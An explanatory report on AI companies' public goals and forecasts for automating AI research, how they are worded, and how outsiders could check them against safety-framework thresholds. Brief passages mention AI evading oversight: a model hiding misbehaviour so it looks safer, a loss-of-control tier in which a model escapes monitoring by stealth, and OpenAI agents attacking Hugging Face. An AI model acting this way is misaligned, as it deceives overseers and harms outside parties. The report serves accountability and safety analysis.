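# Public corporate commitments to build autonomous AI researchers, and how they can be held to account

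## What it means to automate AI research, and why outsiders want to track it

AI R&D automation is the use of AI systems to do some or all of the work of developing AI. Staff at leading developers already delegate much of their programming, and a growing share of their experiments, to their company's own models. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has promised an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

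*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines automating AI research as any use of AI that speeds up progress in AI. This definition includes both a chatbot that fixes one line of code and a laboratory with no people in it. A company that announces it is automating AI research therefore reveals little unless it also specifies which parts of the work it means and how much of each part still needs a person.

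### The work in six phases

Economists who study automation usually start from O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists is too vague to help here. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives a more detailed list of more than sixty tasks in six categories. Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt, but OpenAI used it within three months to classify its own agents' work in *Research acceleration* (2026).

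| Phase | What it covers | A task that belongs to it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Judging whether a new training method deserves a large and expensive trial |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering plans | Planning an experiment that would show whether the method helps |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the code for that experiment |
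| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users | Watching a training run and restoring it after a fault |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, other people's work | Working out why a model scored badly on a test |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Writing a memo on the main results |

A project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is a small example of automated AI research. Karpathy used an agent, an AI model that takes many steps with tools, such as writing and running code, toward a goal that someone has set. He chose the goal, which was to make a small language model train faster, but he and the agent shared the design work. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the person writes a page of instructions on what direction to explore and then leaves. The agent picks a particular change, edits the training program, trains the model for exactly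 five minutes and measures how well it predicts text held back from training. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. It runs about twelve experiments an hour. A person could go through the same steps by hand, but would spend most of the day waiting for results.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agent ran 700 experiments over two days and found 20 improvements. The same 20 changes sped up training of a somewhat larger model by 11%. Karpathy then shared the results himself in an online post.

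The project suits an agent because a single number shows after five minutes whether an idea worked. Much research has no such measure. Epoch AI contrasts adjusting a small model with coordinating five projects at once, across a million lines of code, with no clear criterion of success. This is why automation has advanced unevenly across the phases of research. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) identified coding and debugging as the work AI could speed up most. By August 2026, OpenAI's researchers were using agents more in every phase, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model, reports the same pattern in its developers' ratings of their own work on a five-level scale. Running experiments and deploying models reached level 4, while designing the model's architecture and learning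 algorithms was at level 2 and never passed level 3.

### From tool to independent researcher

At the low end of the range, AI is a tool. It carries out the calculation or search that a person asks for, and the person does everything else. Programmers who pasted snippets from an early chatbot into their own files were using AI this way.

An assistant given set tasks does much more. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) recommends that mathematicians and machine-learning researchers start with an idea and outline a plan that covers the goal, the measure of success, the constraints and what has already failed. The agent then implements, tests, records and revises for hours or days. The person returns to judge the results, and sometimes finds that the agent has worked overnight on an unproductive approach. OpenAI's research intern belongs at this stage, since the company defines it as a system that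 carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction".

At the highest level of automation, the system chooses its own problems. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, illustrates the levels with the career of one of its employees. A newcomer is told to fix a broken export button. An experienced employee gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows under heavy load, and must work out the method. The most senior employees decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic says Claude can now work out the method when people supply the goal, but still falls well short of skilled staff in choosing goals.

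Authors label these stages differently. *The Agentic Researcher* describes its assistant as having the highest degree of autonomy on its scale, although a person supplies the idea. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reserves its top level for a system that identifies important problems without human intervention. That paper also calls for reporting autonomy separately from capability. The separation is useful because a system could choose all its own problems and do poor work on all of them.

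### Time horizon

A model's time horizon is a more measurable yardstick. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developed the measure and describes the method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR assembled more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of the tasks, it paid skilled people to do the work and timed them. It runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve p(t), the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p(t) = 0.5.

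The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than a person would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't imply even odds on each two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work because METR needs a clear criterion that a computer can score. The human times come from people new to the project.

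The measure also has an upper limit. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its tasks cannot support reliable estimates above 16 hours. OpenAI's definition of a research intern includes tasks that would take a skilled researcher "a few days", which exceeds that limit at eight hours a day.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems develop more capable successors, which do the same in turn. The idea goes back to at least 1964, when the computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion". Anthropic says AI has not reached this point and may never do so, but could reach it sooner than most institutions are ready for.

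Whether partial automation leads to RSI is a matter of real dispute, and the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe divided over it. Some participants expected each gain to speed up the next, so that a productivity boost of 20% grows to tenfold and then a hundredfold. Others expected the remaining human work to set the pace. Their argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster, the whole goes faster by a factor of

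1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If AI does 80% of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 3.6. Even if that 80% took no time, the other 20% would limit the speedup to a factor of 5. Anthropic has seen this effect in practice, with human review becoming the bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code.

The main question is whether AI will be able to do the last 20% of the work. If faster research soon automates that part too, the limit disappears. But if AI has so far taken over the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, quick progress on them only means reaching the hard ones sooner. Progress could also level off even if AI takes over nearly all the work, because each further improvement might require more computing and research than the last. Toner and colleagues doubt that evidence will settle the question in advance, because each side can explain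 away an awkward result as temporary.

### Why a pledge of this kind is not a launch date

Outsiders can't check whether a company has built an automated researcher on time as easily as they can check whether a new phone is in the shops. The researcher need never go on sale, because its most valuable user may be the company that built it. Developers often use new models in their own research before releasing them, and a company that gains an advantage this way has reason to keep its best model to itself for longer. Toner and colleagues warn that AI research could accelerate greatly in secret, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating outside the company. They judge that outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it stated in September 2026 that it had reached its first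 goal.

A company that misses its date disappoints investors, as it would with a late phone, but success could affect people who have no dealings with the company. If AI does more of the research, people may understand less about how each new model was made, and if the research goes faster, they have less time to notice a dangerous ability and respond to it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The sample is small, but it includes people who work at the companies automating the research.

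Those companies expect large benefits. OpenAI argues that automated research would lower the cost of advanced AI for everyone, help secure critical infrastructure and produce defences against dangerous AI agents. It also hopes for help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, since an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Anthropic has some evidence for this. It asked a group of Claude agents to work on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result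 did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), which proposes ways to track the process, points out that safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can look safer after training without being safer. The paper adds that automation could help people keep control, because agents leave detailed logs that AI tools can search for errors. But the agents may also produce more code and more decisions than anyone can review. OpenAI wrote that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI" and cannot assume that safety work will keep pace.

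### Delivery and safety conditions

Holding a company to its pledge therefore means checking whether its system does the promised research by the promised date, and whether the company keeps the safety conditions it attached. Checking the research requires a definition of the system, a record of the tasks it attempted and an account of how much people helped. On safety, OpenAI has promised to respond to an unacceptable risk with measures that include "slowing or stopping" development or deployment. Its chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company would withhold further scaling "as needed". To check promises like these, outsiders would have to know what risks the company found, when it found them and what it did next.

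Success on delivery is no evidence of success on safety, or vice versa. A company might build the system it described after ignoring a warning that should have stopped the work. It might also miss its date because it heeded such a warning, and the delay would then be a sign that it had kept its word on safety. OpenAI's pledge is easier to check on delivery, where the company named a month and a year, than on safety, where the words "unacceptable" and "as needed" leave the decision to OpenAI.

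## What the companies have promised, and in what words

OpenAI announced its two dates on 28 October 2025, in a livestream with Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist. In the hour-long video, which OpenAI (2025) also used to explain its new corporate structure and answer questions from the public, Pachocki gave the dates first. He started from time horizons. Current models could handle tasks that take people about five hours, he said, pointing to their results in contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics, and he expected that figure to keep rising quickly. (METR's estimate for GPT-5, from a different set of tasks, was less than half as long.)

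Pachocki said that by September 2026 OpenAI planned to have "quite capable AI research interns" that would use a great deal of computing power and "meaningfully accelerate our researchers". By March 2028 it hoped to have "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects", which he also called a "fully automated AI researcher". He warned that the company might be "quite wrong" about the dates.

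Altman was more tentative. He called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have "sort of an intern-level AI research assistant" by the first date and "a legitimate AI researcher" by the second, and added, "We have set goals and missed them miserably before." In a post on X he called the dates "internal goals" and said the intern would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips used to train and run AI models. He wrote, "We may totally fail at this goal", but thought the potential effects were so large that being open about the plan was in the public interest.

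Altman used firmer words for other plans in the same livestream. He spoke of commitments to about 30 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, costing about $1.4 trillion, and of a $25 billion commitment to curing disease and making society more resilient to AI. He also hoped to add a gigawatt of capacity every week, but said "we're not committing to this yet". The research dates were goals, and Pachocki presented them as OpenAI's current thinking and plans.

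OpenAI therefore did not guarantee an automated researcher by March 2028, but its hedged dates still matter. Altman called the work "the core thrust of our research program", and in September 2026 the company announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the first goal. Because OpenAI took public credit for that, outsiders can fairly count it as a failure if the company misses another goal.

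Most of the hedging disappeared in the press. Bellan (2025) reported that OpenAI was "tracking toward" its goals, but the headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, replaced "plausible" with "will". Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information called the dates a "very specific prediction". Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, wrote that the system would do original scientific research "from start to finish", which is a reasonable guess at what Pachocki meant but more than he said.

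### How the wording changed

OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date but has described what it expects by then in different ways. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) made an automated AI researcher the first of the company's three main goals and described it as a system that would "increasingly automate the research process itself" while remaining "steerable, accountable, and connected to people". They wrote in June that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems working with its staff.

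In June Pachocki and Altman described how much of the company's work AI would do, whereas in October Pachocki had described what a system would be able to do. They didn't say how large a fraction is significant or how they would measure it. If OpenAI counts lines of code or hours of running time, it could reach a large fraction with many agents that each do small tasks, without any of them delivering a larger project. Reaching a large fraction would be much harder if OpenAI counted decisions about what to study.

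In September 2026 OpenAI again described its goal as a system, saying it aimed "to safely build an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision". This system would advance both deep learning (the technique behind current AI models) and alignment. OpenAI dropped the words "fully" and "autonomously" from the description. It also reported "strong progress" toward the March 2028 date.

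The new wording makes it easier for OpenAI to claim success, because the company can reach its goal without removing people from the process. Suppose that in March 2028 a system completes large projects while a researcher checks its work every few days and sometimes changes its direction. That system would fit the September description, but critics could reasonably deny that it was "fully automated".

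OpenAI has not conceded that the system will be less capable, nor has it withdrawn what it said in October. A scientist who can run a two-year project alone may still have a supervisor, so a system could be both supervised and autonomous in Pachocki's original sense. "Can work under human supervision" also doesn't mean that the system will always have a supervisor.

If the system could finish the project alone and a person watches in case it does something dangerous, supervision is a safety measure and the original goal still stands. But if the system regularly gets stuck and needs a person's help, OpenAI will have built something closer to a better intern. An outsider would need a record of how often people intervened, and why, to tell which is the case.

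OpenAI presents human involvement as a choice. Altman and Pachocki wrote that "entirely automating everything" would be unfulfilling and dangerous. In his September essay, Pachocki argued that the hard part of automating AI research is doing it in a way that "keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". This is a good reason to want supervision, and OpenAI may well mean it. But the company could also use it to present human help as a choice if the system turned out to need that help.

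Reporters again described a bolder target than OpenAI had. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, wrote that the 2028 system could set its own research questions. OpenAI had not said so, and it stressed in its post that people still set its research priorities. In the headline of *OpenAI最新内部数据公开！2028年实现全自动AI研究* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 went further and announced fully automated AI research in 2028.

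OpenAI also added conditions over the year. In October 2025 it attached no conditions to the dates, though Pachocki described the company's approach to safety and Altman said he could imagine the whole world wanting to "carefully study this together" before recursive self-improvement began. In June Altman and Pachocki called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown. By September OpenAI had promised to slow or stop if it found an unacceptable risk. It also wrote that whether to proceed with rapid recursive self-improvement must depend on human control and "informed democratic choices", but did not say who would make those choices.

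In its September post, OpenAI calls the research intern a "goal" and its promise to slow or stop a "commitment". OpenAI said it had acted on this commitment by pausing some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Taken literally, this wording binds OpenAI more firmly to slowing or stopping than to meeting its date for the intern.

### Pledges, goals, forecasts and missions

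Other companies and their leaders have made statements that sound similar but bind them to different degrees. A pledge is a commitment to do something. A goal is something the speaker is trying to do and may fail at. A forecast is an estimate of what will happen, whoever brings it about, so a forecaster who turns out to be wrong has broken no promise. A mission is a purpose without a deadline. OpenAI's dates are goals by these definitions, though people often call them a pledge because the company published them and later reported on its progress.

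The nearest parallel is the plan of Recursive Superintelligence, a startup led by Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce. According to The Next Web's *A four-month-old startup just raised $650 million to build AI* (2026), Recursive wanted first to train a system with the abilities of "50,000 doctors" (presumably people with doctorates) to automate AI research, and then to run a "Level 1" autonomous training system, with a public launch targeted for mid-2026. At the time, the company had fewer than 30 employees and no product, and investors valued it at $4.65 billion.

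In a press release that Amazon (2026) published on 28 July, Recursive announced a $410 million cloud computing agreement and described its first public results. Its automated research system had set records on three benchmarks, including the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. But Recursive didn't mention "Level 1" or a public launch. The system behind the records may be Level 1 under another name, but benchmark results are not the launch that the company had planned. Since Recursive had not said publicly what "Level 1" must be able to do, it would be hard to prove that the company had missed its target.

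In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement at 30% by the end of 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028. He based this forecast on public information and published it in his personal newsletter, so it doesn't commit Anthropic to anything.

Clark argues that AI mostly advances through unglamorous engineering. Researchers make a working system larger, see what breaks, fix it and repeat. AI systems are already good at many of these steps, so they could advance the field without brilliant ideas, though more slowly. He gives 2027 lower odds because he thinks some creativity is necessary and AI has shown little of it so far. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*, the AI researcher Herbie Bradley disagrees with part of this. Bradley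 expects models to take over the work of junior researchers but to lack the research taste needed to put together a coherent long-term agenda.

Clark defines the event he forecasts as the arrival of a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". If that doesn't happen by the end of 2028, he says, it would reveal "some fundamental deficiency" in current methods. It is less clear how anyone would know that it had happened, because a company could have a system able to build its successor without ever using it to build one.

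Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2030 and possibly in 2029 (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). AGI is usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He gave no date for self-improvement. He said all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on it, but that so far there was only "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive.

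Other statements are vaguer. Anthropic says Claude could "soon" automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The article also quotes Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, as saying "We are in the Singularity", a term for the point at which AI progress outruns human understanding. His claim is about the present, so it sets no target to check. Clark also cites the startup Mirendil, which wants to build "systems that excel at AI R&D", and Google DeepMind's view that alignment research should be automated "when feasible".

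The table sets these statements side by side. None of the speakers named an outside judge.

| Speaker | Object | Date | Hedge | Conditions | Who judges success | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Research intern | September 2026 | "Plausible"; "may totally fail" | None attached | OpenAI, as it turned out | Goal |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | System that delivers larger projects autonomously | March 2028 | Same as above | None attached | Not stated | Goal |
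| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | AI does a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research, alongside staff | March 2028 | "May" | System stays steerable and accountable | Not stated | Forecast about a goal |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated researcher that can work under human supervision | March 2028 | None on the date | Slow or stop if risk is unacceptable | Not stated; OpenAI decides what risk is unacceptable | Goal, with a safety pledge |
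| Recursive, May 2026 | Public launch of "Level 1" training system | Mid-2026 | "Targeted" | None reported | Not stated | Goal |
| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor | End of 2028 | About 60% | None | Not stated | Forecast |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | AGI | Around 2030, perhaps 2029 | Gives a range | None reported | Not stated | Forecast |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | AI automates nearly all AI research and engineering | "Soon" | "Could" | None reported | Not stated | Forecast |
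| Mirendil, by May 2026 | Systems that excel at AI research | None | None | None reported | Not stated | Mission |

### What a company gains by naming a date

Altman's stated reason was the public interest. He also called AGI a "hugely overloaded" term. Instead of trying again to define it, he said, it would be better to aim for a true automated researcher by March 2028 "and define what that means". Employers and legislators can plan around a date in a way that they can't plan around a disputed definition. But the date is much less useful if the company doesn't define what counts as a true automated researcher.

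Another public-interest argument for openness applies especially to AI research. One of the people behind OpenAI's September post argued that recursive self-improvement would by default take place inside a few leading laboratories, as 机器之心 reported, and urged other AI companies to be equally open. OpenAI wants the law to require companies to track their progress publicly. Publishing first can serve the public and also help a company influence such a law, because legislators may adopt the measures it already uses.

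Warnings and forecasts can be hard to separate. Hassabis told Axios that he had chosen some terms that were "a little bit provocative", including "foothills of the singularity" for where humanity stood, partly to make governments and economists take AI more seriously. This is a reason not to treat a public forecast as a neutral estimate, though it doesn't make his dates insincere.

Money is another likely motive. Altman said that if Pachocki's work succeeded, OpenAI would need much more than the $1.4 trillion of computing capacity it had already committed to. A research goal with a date makes spending on this scale easier to explain to investors. The timing also fits this motive. OpenAI announced the goals on the day it completed its restructuring, which Harvey noted would let the for-profit side raise huge amounts of capital. It published the June plan on the day it confidentially filed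 draft papers for a stock-market listing. The Chinese outlet 新智元 doubted in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026) that this was a coincidence, and saw a pattern of OpenAI presenting a grand vision with each important corporate step. Still, timing is weak evidence of motive, since a company might reasonably explain its plans whenever it changes its structure.

Recursive shows how much investors will pay for the idea alone. Its founders include former research leaders from Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which suggests that an ambitious goal also helps with hiring. People who can choose among the best-funded laboratories may prefer one that says it will soon reach the most important milestone. A date also helps teams within a company decide what to work on. Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but was not prioritizing this, because of the urgency it felt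 about recursive self-improvement and automated alignment research.

### Whether dates feed a race

The main objection to announcing a date is that rivals will try to beat it. If one laboratory says it will automate its research by March 2028, others may fear that it will then improve its models too fast for them to catch up. That gives them a reason to move faster and spend less time on safety, which in turn gives the first laboratory a reason to hurry. Pachocki cited this pressure when he wrote that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier". He added that he did not necessarily think accelerating the field was the right collective choice.

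Announced goals can also make forecasts look more certain than they are. Clark counts OpenAI's September 2026 goal, and the money behind similar projects, among his reasons to expect progress. Well-funded effort does make success more likely. But if companies then treat forecasts like his as a reason to hurry, goals and forecasts will reinforce each other without any new evidence about what AI can do.

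A date also makes it harder to slow down. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. But if OpenAI slowed its own work, it might miss a goal it had announced to the world and to potential investors. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* found that the call for coordinated slowing sat "somewhat awkwardly" beside the goal of an automated researcher. Kahn saw a circular argument in Pachocki's essay, because its best reason for quickly training much smarter models was to defend against the dangers of other AI. Anthropic's position has a similar tension. It says Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering. Yet it has also called on the industry to slow down before AI can develop its own successor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated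 research intern*.

The usual reply is that secrecy would be worse. *Quotes on OpenAI's timelines to automated research*, a set of notes on the October livestream, credits the writer Zvi Mowshowitz with pointing out that OpenAI is at least sharing its plans. If Hassabis is right that every leading laboratory is already working on self-improvement, silence would have hidden little from OpenAI's competitors and would mainly have kept the public from knowing how soon the company expected to succeed.

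This is a strong argument for publishing plans and progress, but it doesn't show that a company needs a target date. OpenAI could have warned the public with a forecast, such as "we think there is a 50% chance of this by March 2028", and the conditions under which it would stop. A forecast would have put less pressure on the company to meet a deadline. It would also have made the company harder to hold to account, because a 50% forecast isn't proved wrong if the event doesn't happen. It is unknown whether the October dates made any rival move faster. Recursive started a few months after the livestream, but its founders could have had the same idea without OpenAI's encouragement.

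## How to define an autonomous researcher so that a claim can be checked

Altman wanted OpenAI to define what a true automated researcher is, and the choice of definition matters in practice. After OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built its research intern, the forecasting service FutureSearch estimated a 43% chance that the announcement met a milestone requiring an "autonomous" system. The announcement was public, so the doubt was mostly about what "autonomous" means.

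People often describe an autonomous researcher as AI that does original research without human direction. To check a company's claim to have built one, an outsider needs to know who picks the problem, how long the tasks are, how often people step in and how often the system succeeds. The outsider also needs to know how original and broad the work is, what it costs compared with a person's work, and who judges it.

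### How one system can pass or fail

In a hypothetical test, a company's staff choose 100 questions about how to train models, each of which would take a skilled researcher about three weeks. The company's system answers 70 to the staff's satisfaction, at three times the cost of a person, but it needs help with 50 of those 70. If the company promised a system that can answer half of such questions, it has succeeded. The table shows how changing any one part of that definition turns the success into a failure.

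| Variable | Definition the system meets | Stricter definition it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the problem | Staff | The system, whose own choices are mostly trivial |
| Task length | Three weeks of human work | Three months, at which it answers 20 questions in 100 |
| Interventions | Any amount of help | No help, which leaves 20 answers |
| Success rate | Half the questions | Nine questions in ten |
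| Originality | New to the company | New to the field, which leaves 10 answers |
| Breadth | Training methods | All of AI research, including areas where it rarely succeeds |
| Cost | Up to five times a person's | No more than a person's |
| Who judges | The staff who asked | Outside reviewers, who accept 40 answers |

Real tests raise the same problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, describes a test in which OpenAI asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser. Experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. One observer might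 count this as 41 hours of autonomous work, while another might count two shorter tasks because a person stepped in between them to point out that the first result wasn't good enough.

Success rates depend on how many attempts count. The security company Irregular gave Astra ten long hacking scenarios, and OpenAI reports that Astra solved nine of them at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average. In hacking, a successful attack is obvious, so a system that succeeds once in several tries is still very useful. But a researcher with several conflicting answers has to work out which one is right, so the average success rate is usually a better guide to research ability.

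Originality is harder to define. In another test, ExploitBench, Astra received a description of a known software flaw and had to build an attack on it. It failed, but it recalled a different published flaw and used that one to take control of the program. ExploitBench gives full credit for any attack that takes control of the program, while a similar test, ExploitGym, counts only attacks that use the intended flaw. A definition of research also needs a rule for recalled results, because a system with a very good memory could present an old result in new words.

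Whether an AI system passes a test can depend on which human standard it is held to. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. A company that compared its model with contractors could have announced a success on that task.

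### Anthropic's threshold

Companies have already had to define automated AI research for their safety frameworks, the policies they publish for limiting severe risks. These frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards, and several of the thresholds concern AI research.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model can cross the threshold in two ways. It can become able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost, or AI progress can accelerate dramatically, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic takes "dramatically" to mean at least double both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it has seen over three or more generations of models without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that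 automation, rather than more staff or computing power, caused much of the increase, and that continuing the trend would speed progress up further.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress, a developer in a normal year uses three times as much computing power as the year before and finds methods that are three times as efficient. Together these have the same effect as 3 × 3 = 9 times the computing power. Gains multiply from year to year, so two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81. A developer that achieves an 81-fold gain in one year has therefore doubled its rate of progress. An 18-fold gain is twice the normal yearly gain, but only about 1.3 times the normal rate of progress, since log 18 / log 9 ≈ 1.3.

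This test is demanding for automated research, which can improve methods much more easily than it can build data centres. If computing power still grows threefold in the year, methods must become 27 times as efficient to reach an 81-fold total gain. At the normal threefold yearly improvement, that would take three years. Doubling every researcher's productivity might fall far short of this, and Anthropic warns against confusing it with doubling the pace of progress.

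Anthropic revised the test in July to settle a case that had come up in discussion, in which progress is much faster than it would be without AI tools but no faster than before, because other sources of progress are drying up. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, which it intends to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

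The decision makes sense for a threshold meant to warn of runaway progress. But it means that AI could do nearly all of Anthropic's research without crossing the threshold, as long as people were still needed for the rest and the overall pace had not doubled. A test of speed is therefore a poor way to check whether a company has built an automated researcher. The pace of research also depends on the supply of chips, so it could stay flat after a company succeeds if chips are short, or jump without any such success if the company suddenly gets more of them.

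Anthropic also has a rule based on how it uses its models. Its regular risk reports must cover any internal model it deploys for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", whether or not it has released the model. An outsider could learn more about whether such a system exists from this rule than from the speed test, because the rule concerns what the system is doing now.

### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds

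The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it has the same impact as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model reaches Critical if it either is a superhuman research scientist or delivers a generation's worth of model improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such a step took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

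Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework separates ability from speed. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of "any team" of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at about the same total cost. "Any team" could mean every such team or just one, and the automation level would be far easier to reach if it means just one. A model reaches the acceleration level if people have used it to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past.

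| Company and version | Level | Ability | Cost limit | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Automated R&D (either test is enough) | Replaces all research scientists and engineers | Five times human cost | Double the rate of progress, plausibly because of AI |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | Like a mid-career engineer for every researcher | None | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical (either test is enough) | Superhuman research scientist | None | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time |
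| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation | Does the work of "any team" improving AI | About human cost | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration | None | None | Substantially faster than in the past |

The thresholds differ widely even where they sound alike. If a research team costs $10 million a year, a system that does the same work for $40 million is cheap enough to meet Anthropic's threshold but too expensive to meet Google DeepMind's. The speed tests differ even more. On the figures in Anthropic's example, OpenAI's rate of five times normal, sustained for a full year, would mean a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, compared with 81-fold for Anthropic's threshold. The comparison is rough because OpenAI counts generations of models and requires that pace for only several months.

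Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model may have reached a new level, then decides by making "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. That caution is sensible when deciding whether to add safeguards, but an outsider could not use the same procedure to determine whether OpenAI had kept a promise.

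The same document has a separate scale for loss of control. Its top tier describes a model that outperforms the best human experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is escaping human control. The stealth condition makes this tier unsuitable as a definition of an autonomous researcher, because it excludes a model that meets the other two conditions but does all its work in plain view.

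### What the companies say about their newest models

OpenAI's ratings changed during 2026. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covered three models, none of which reached High for self-improvement. On 3 September OpenAI gave the same verdict on GPT-6 Astra. It based this on five tests, in which Astra had to:

- find bugs in OpenAI's own research experiments;
- write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's hardware;
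- speed up the training of a small language model on one chip;
- improve existing open models within five hours each;
- solve 72 machine-learning problems like those in online competitions.

The debugging test is the closest to everyday research. It contains 41 real bugs that took experienced researchers hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41, but OpenAI says this was below the mark that would indicate High. In all five tests, someone else has already chosen the problem. OpenAI also cautions that success with a small training program does not show that a model can "design, derisk, and operate frontier scale pretraining runs".

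The rating changed with the next version, which OpenAI released on 17 November as two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released the same day, rated Astra High for self-improvement and Sol below High. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the company for admitting this "rather than dodging", but did not expect its extra monitoring and alignment checks to be enough when it mattered most. OpenAI called Astra the first model at this level that it was deploying externally, which leaves open whether an internal model had reached High earlier.

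Google DeepMind lists both of its machine-learning research levels as "not reached" in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, according to FutureSearch. In October, FutureSearch estimated a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report reaching one of them before the end of 2027.

Anthropic gives its verdicts mainly in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Anthropic has said that Claude falls well short of skilled staff in choosing goals. A model with that weakness could not replace the company's entire research staff, but this doesn't settle whether it meets the speed test.

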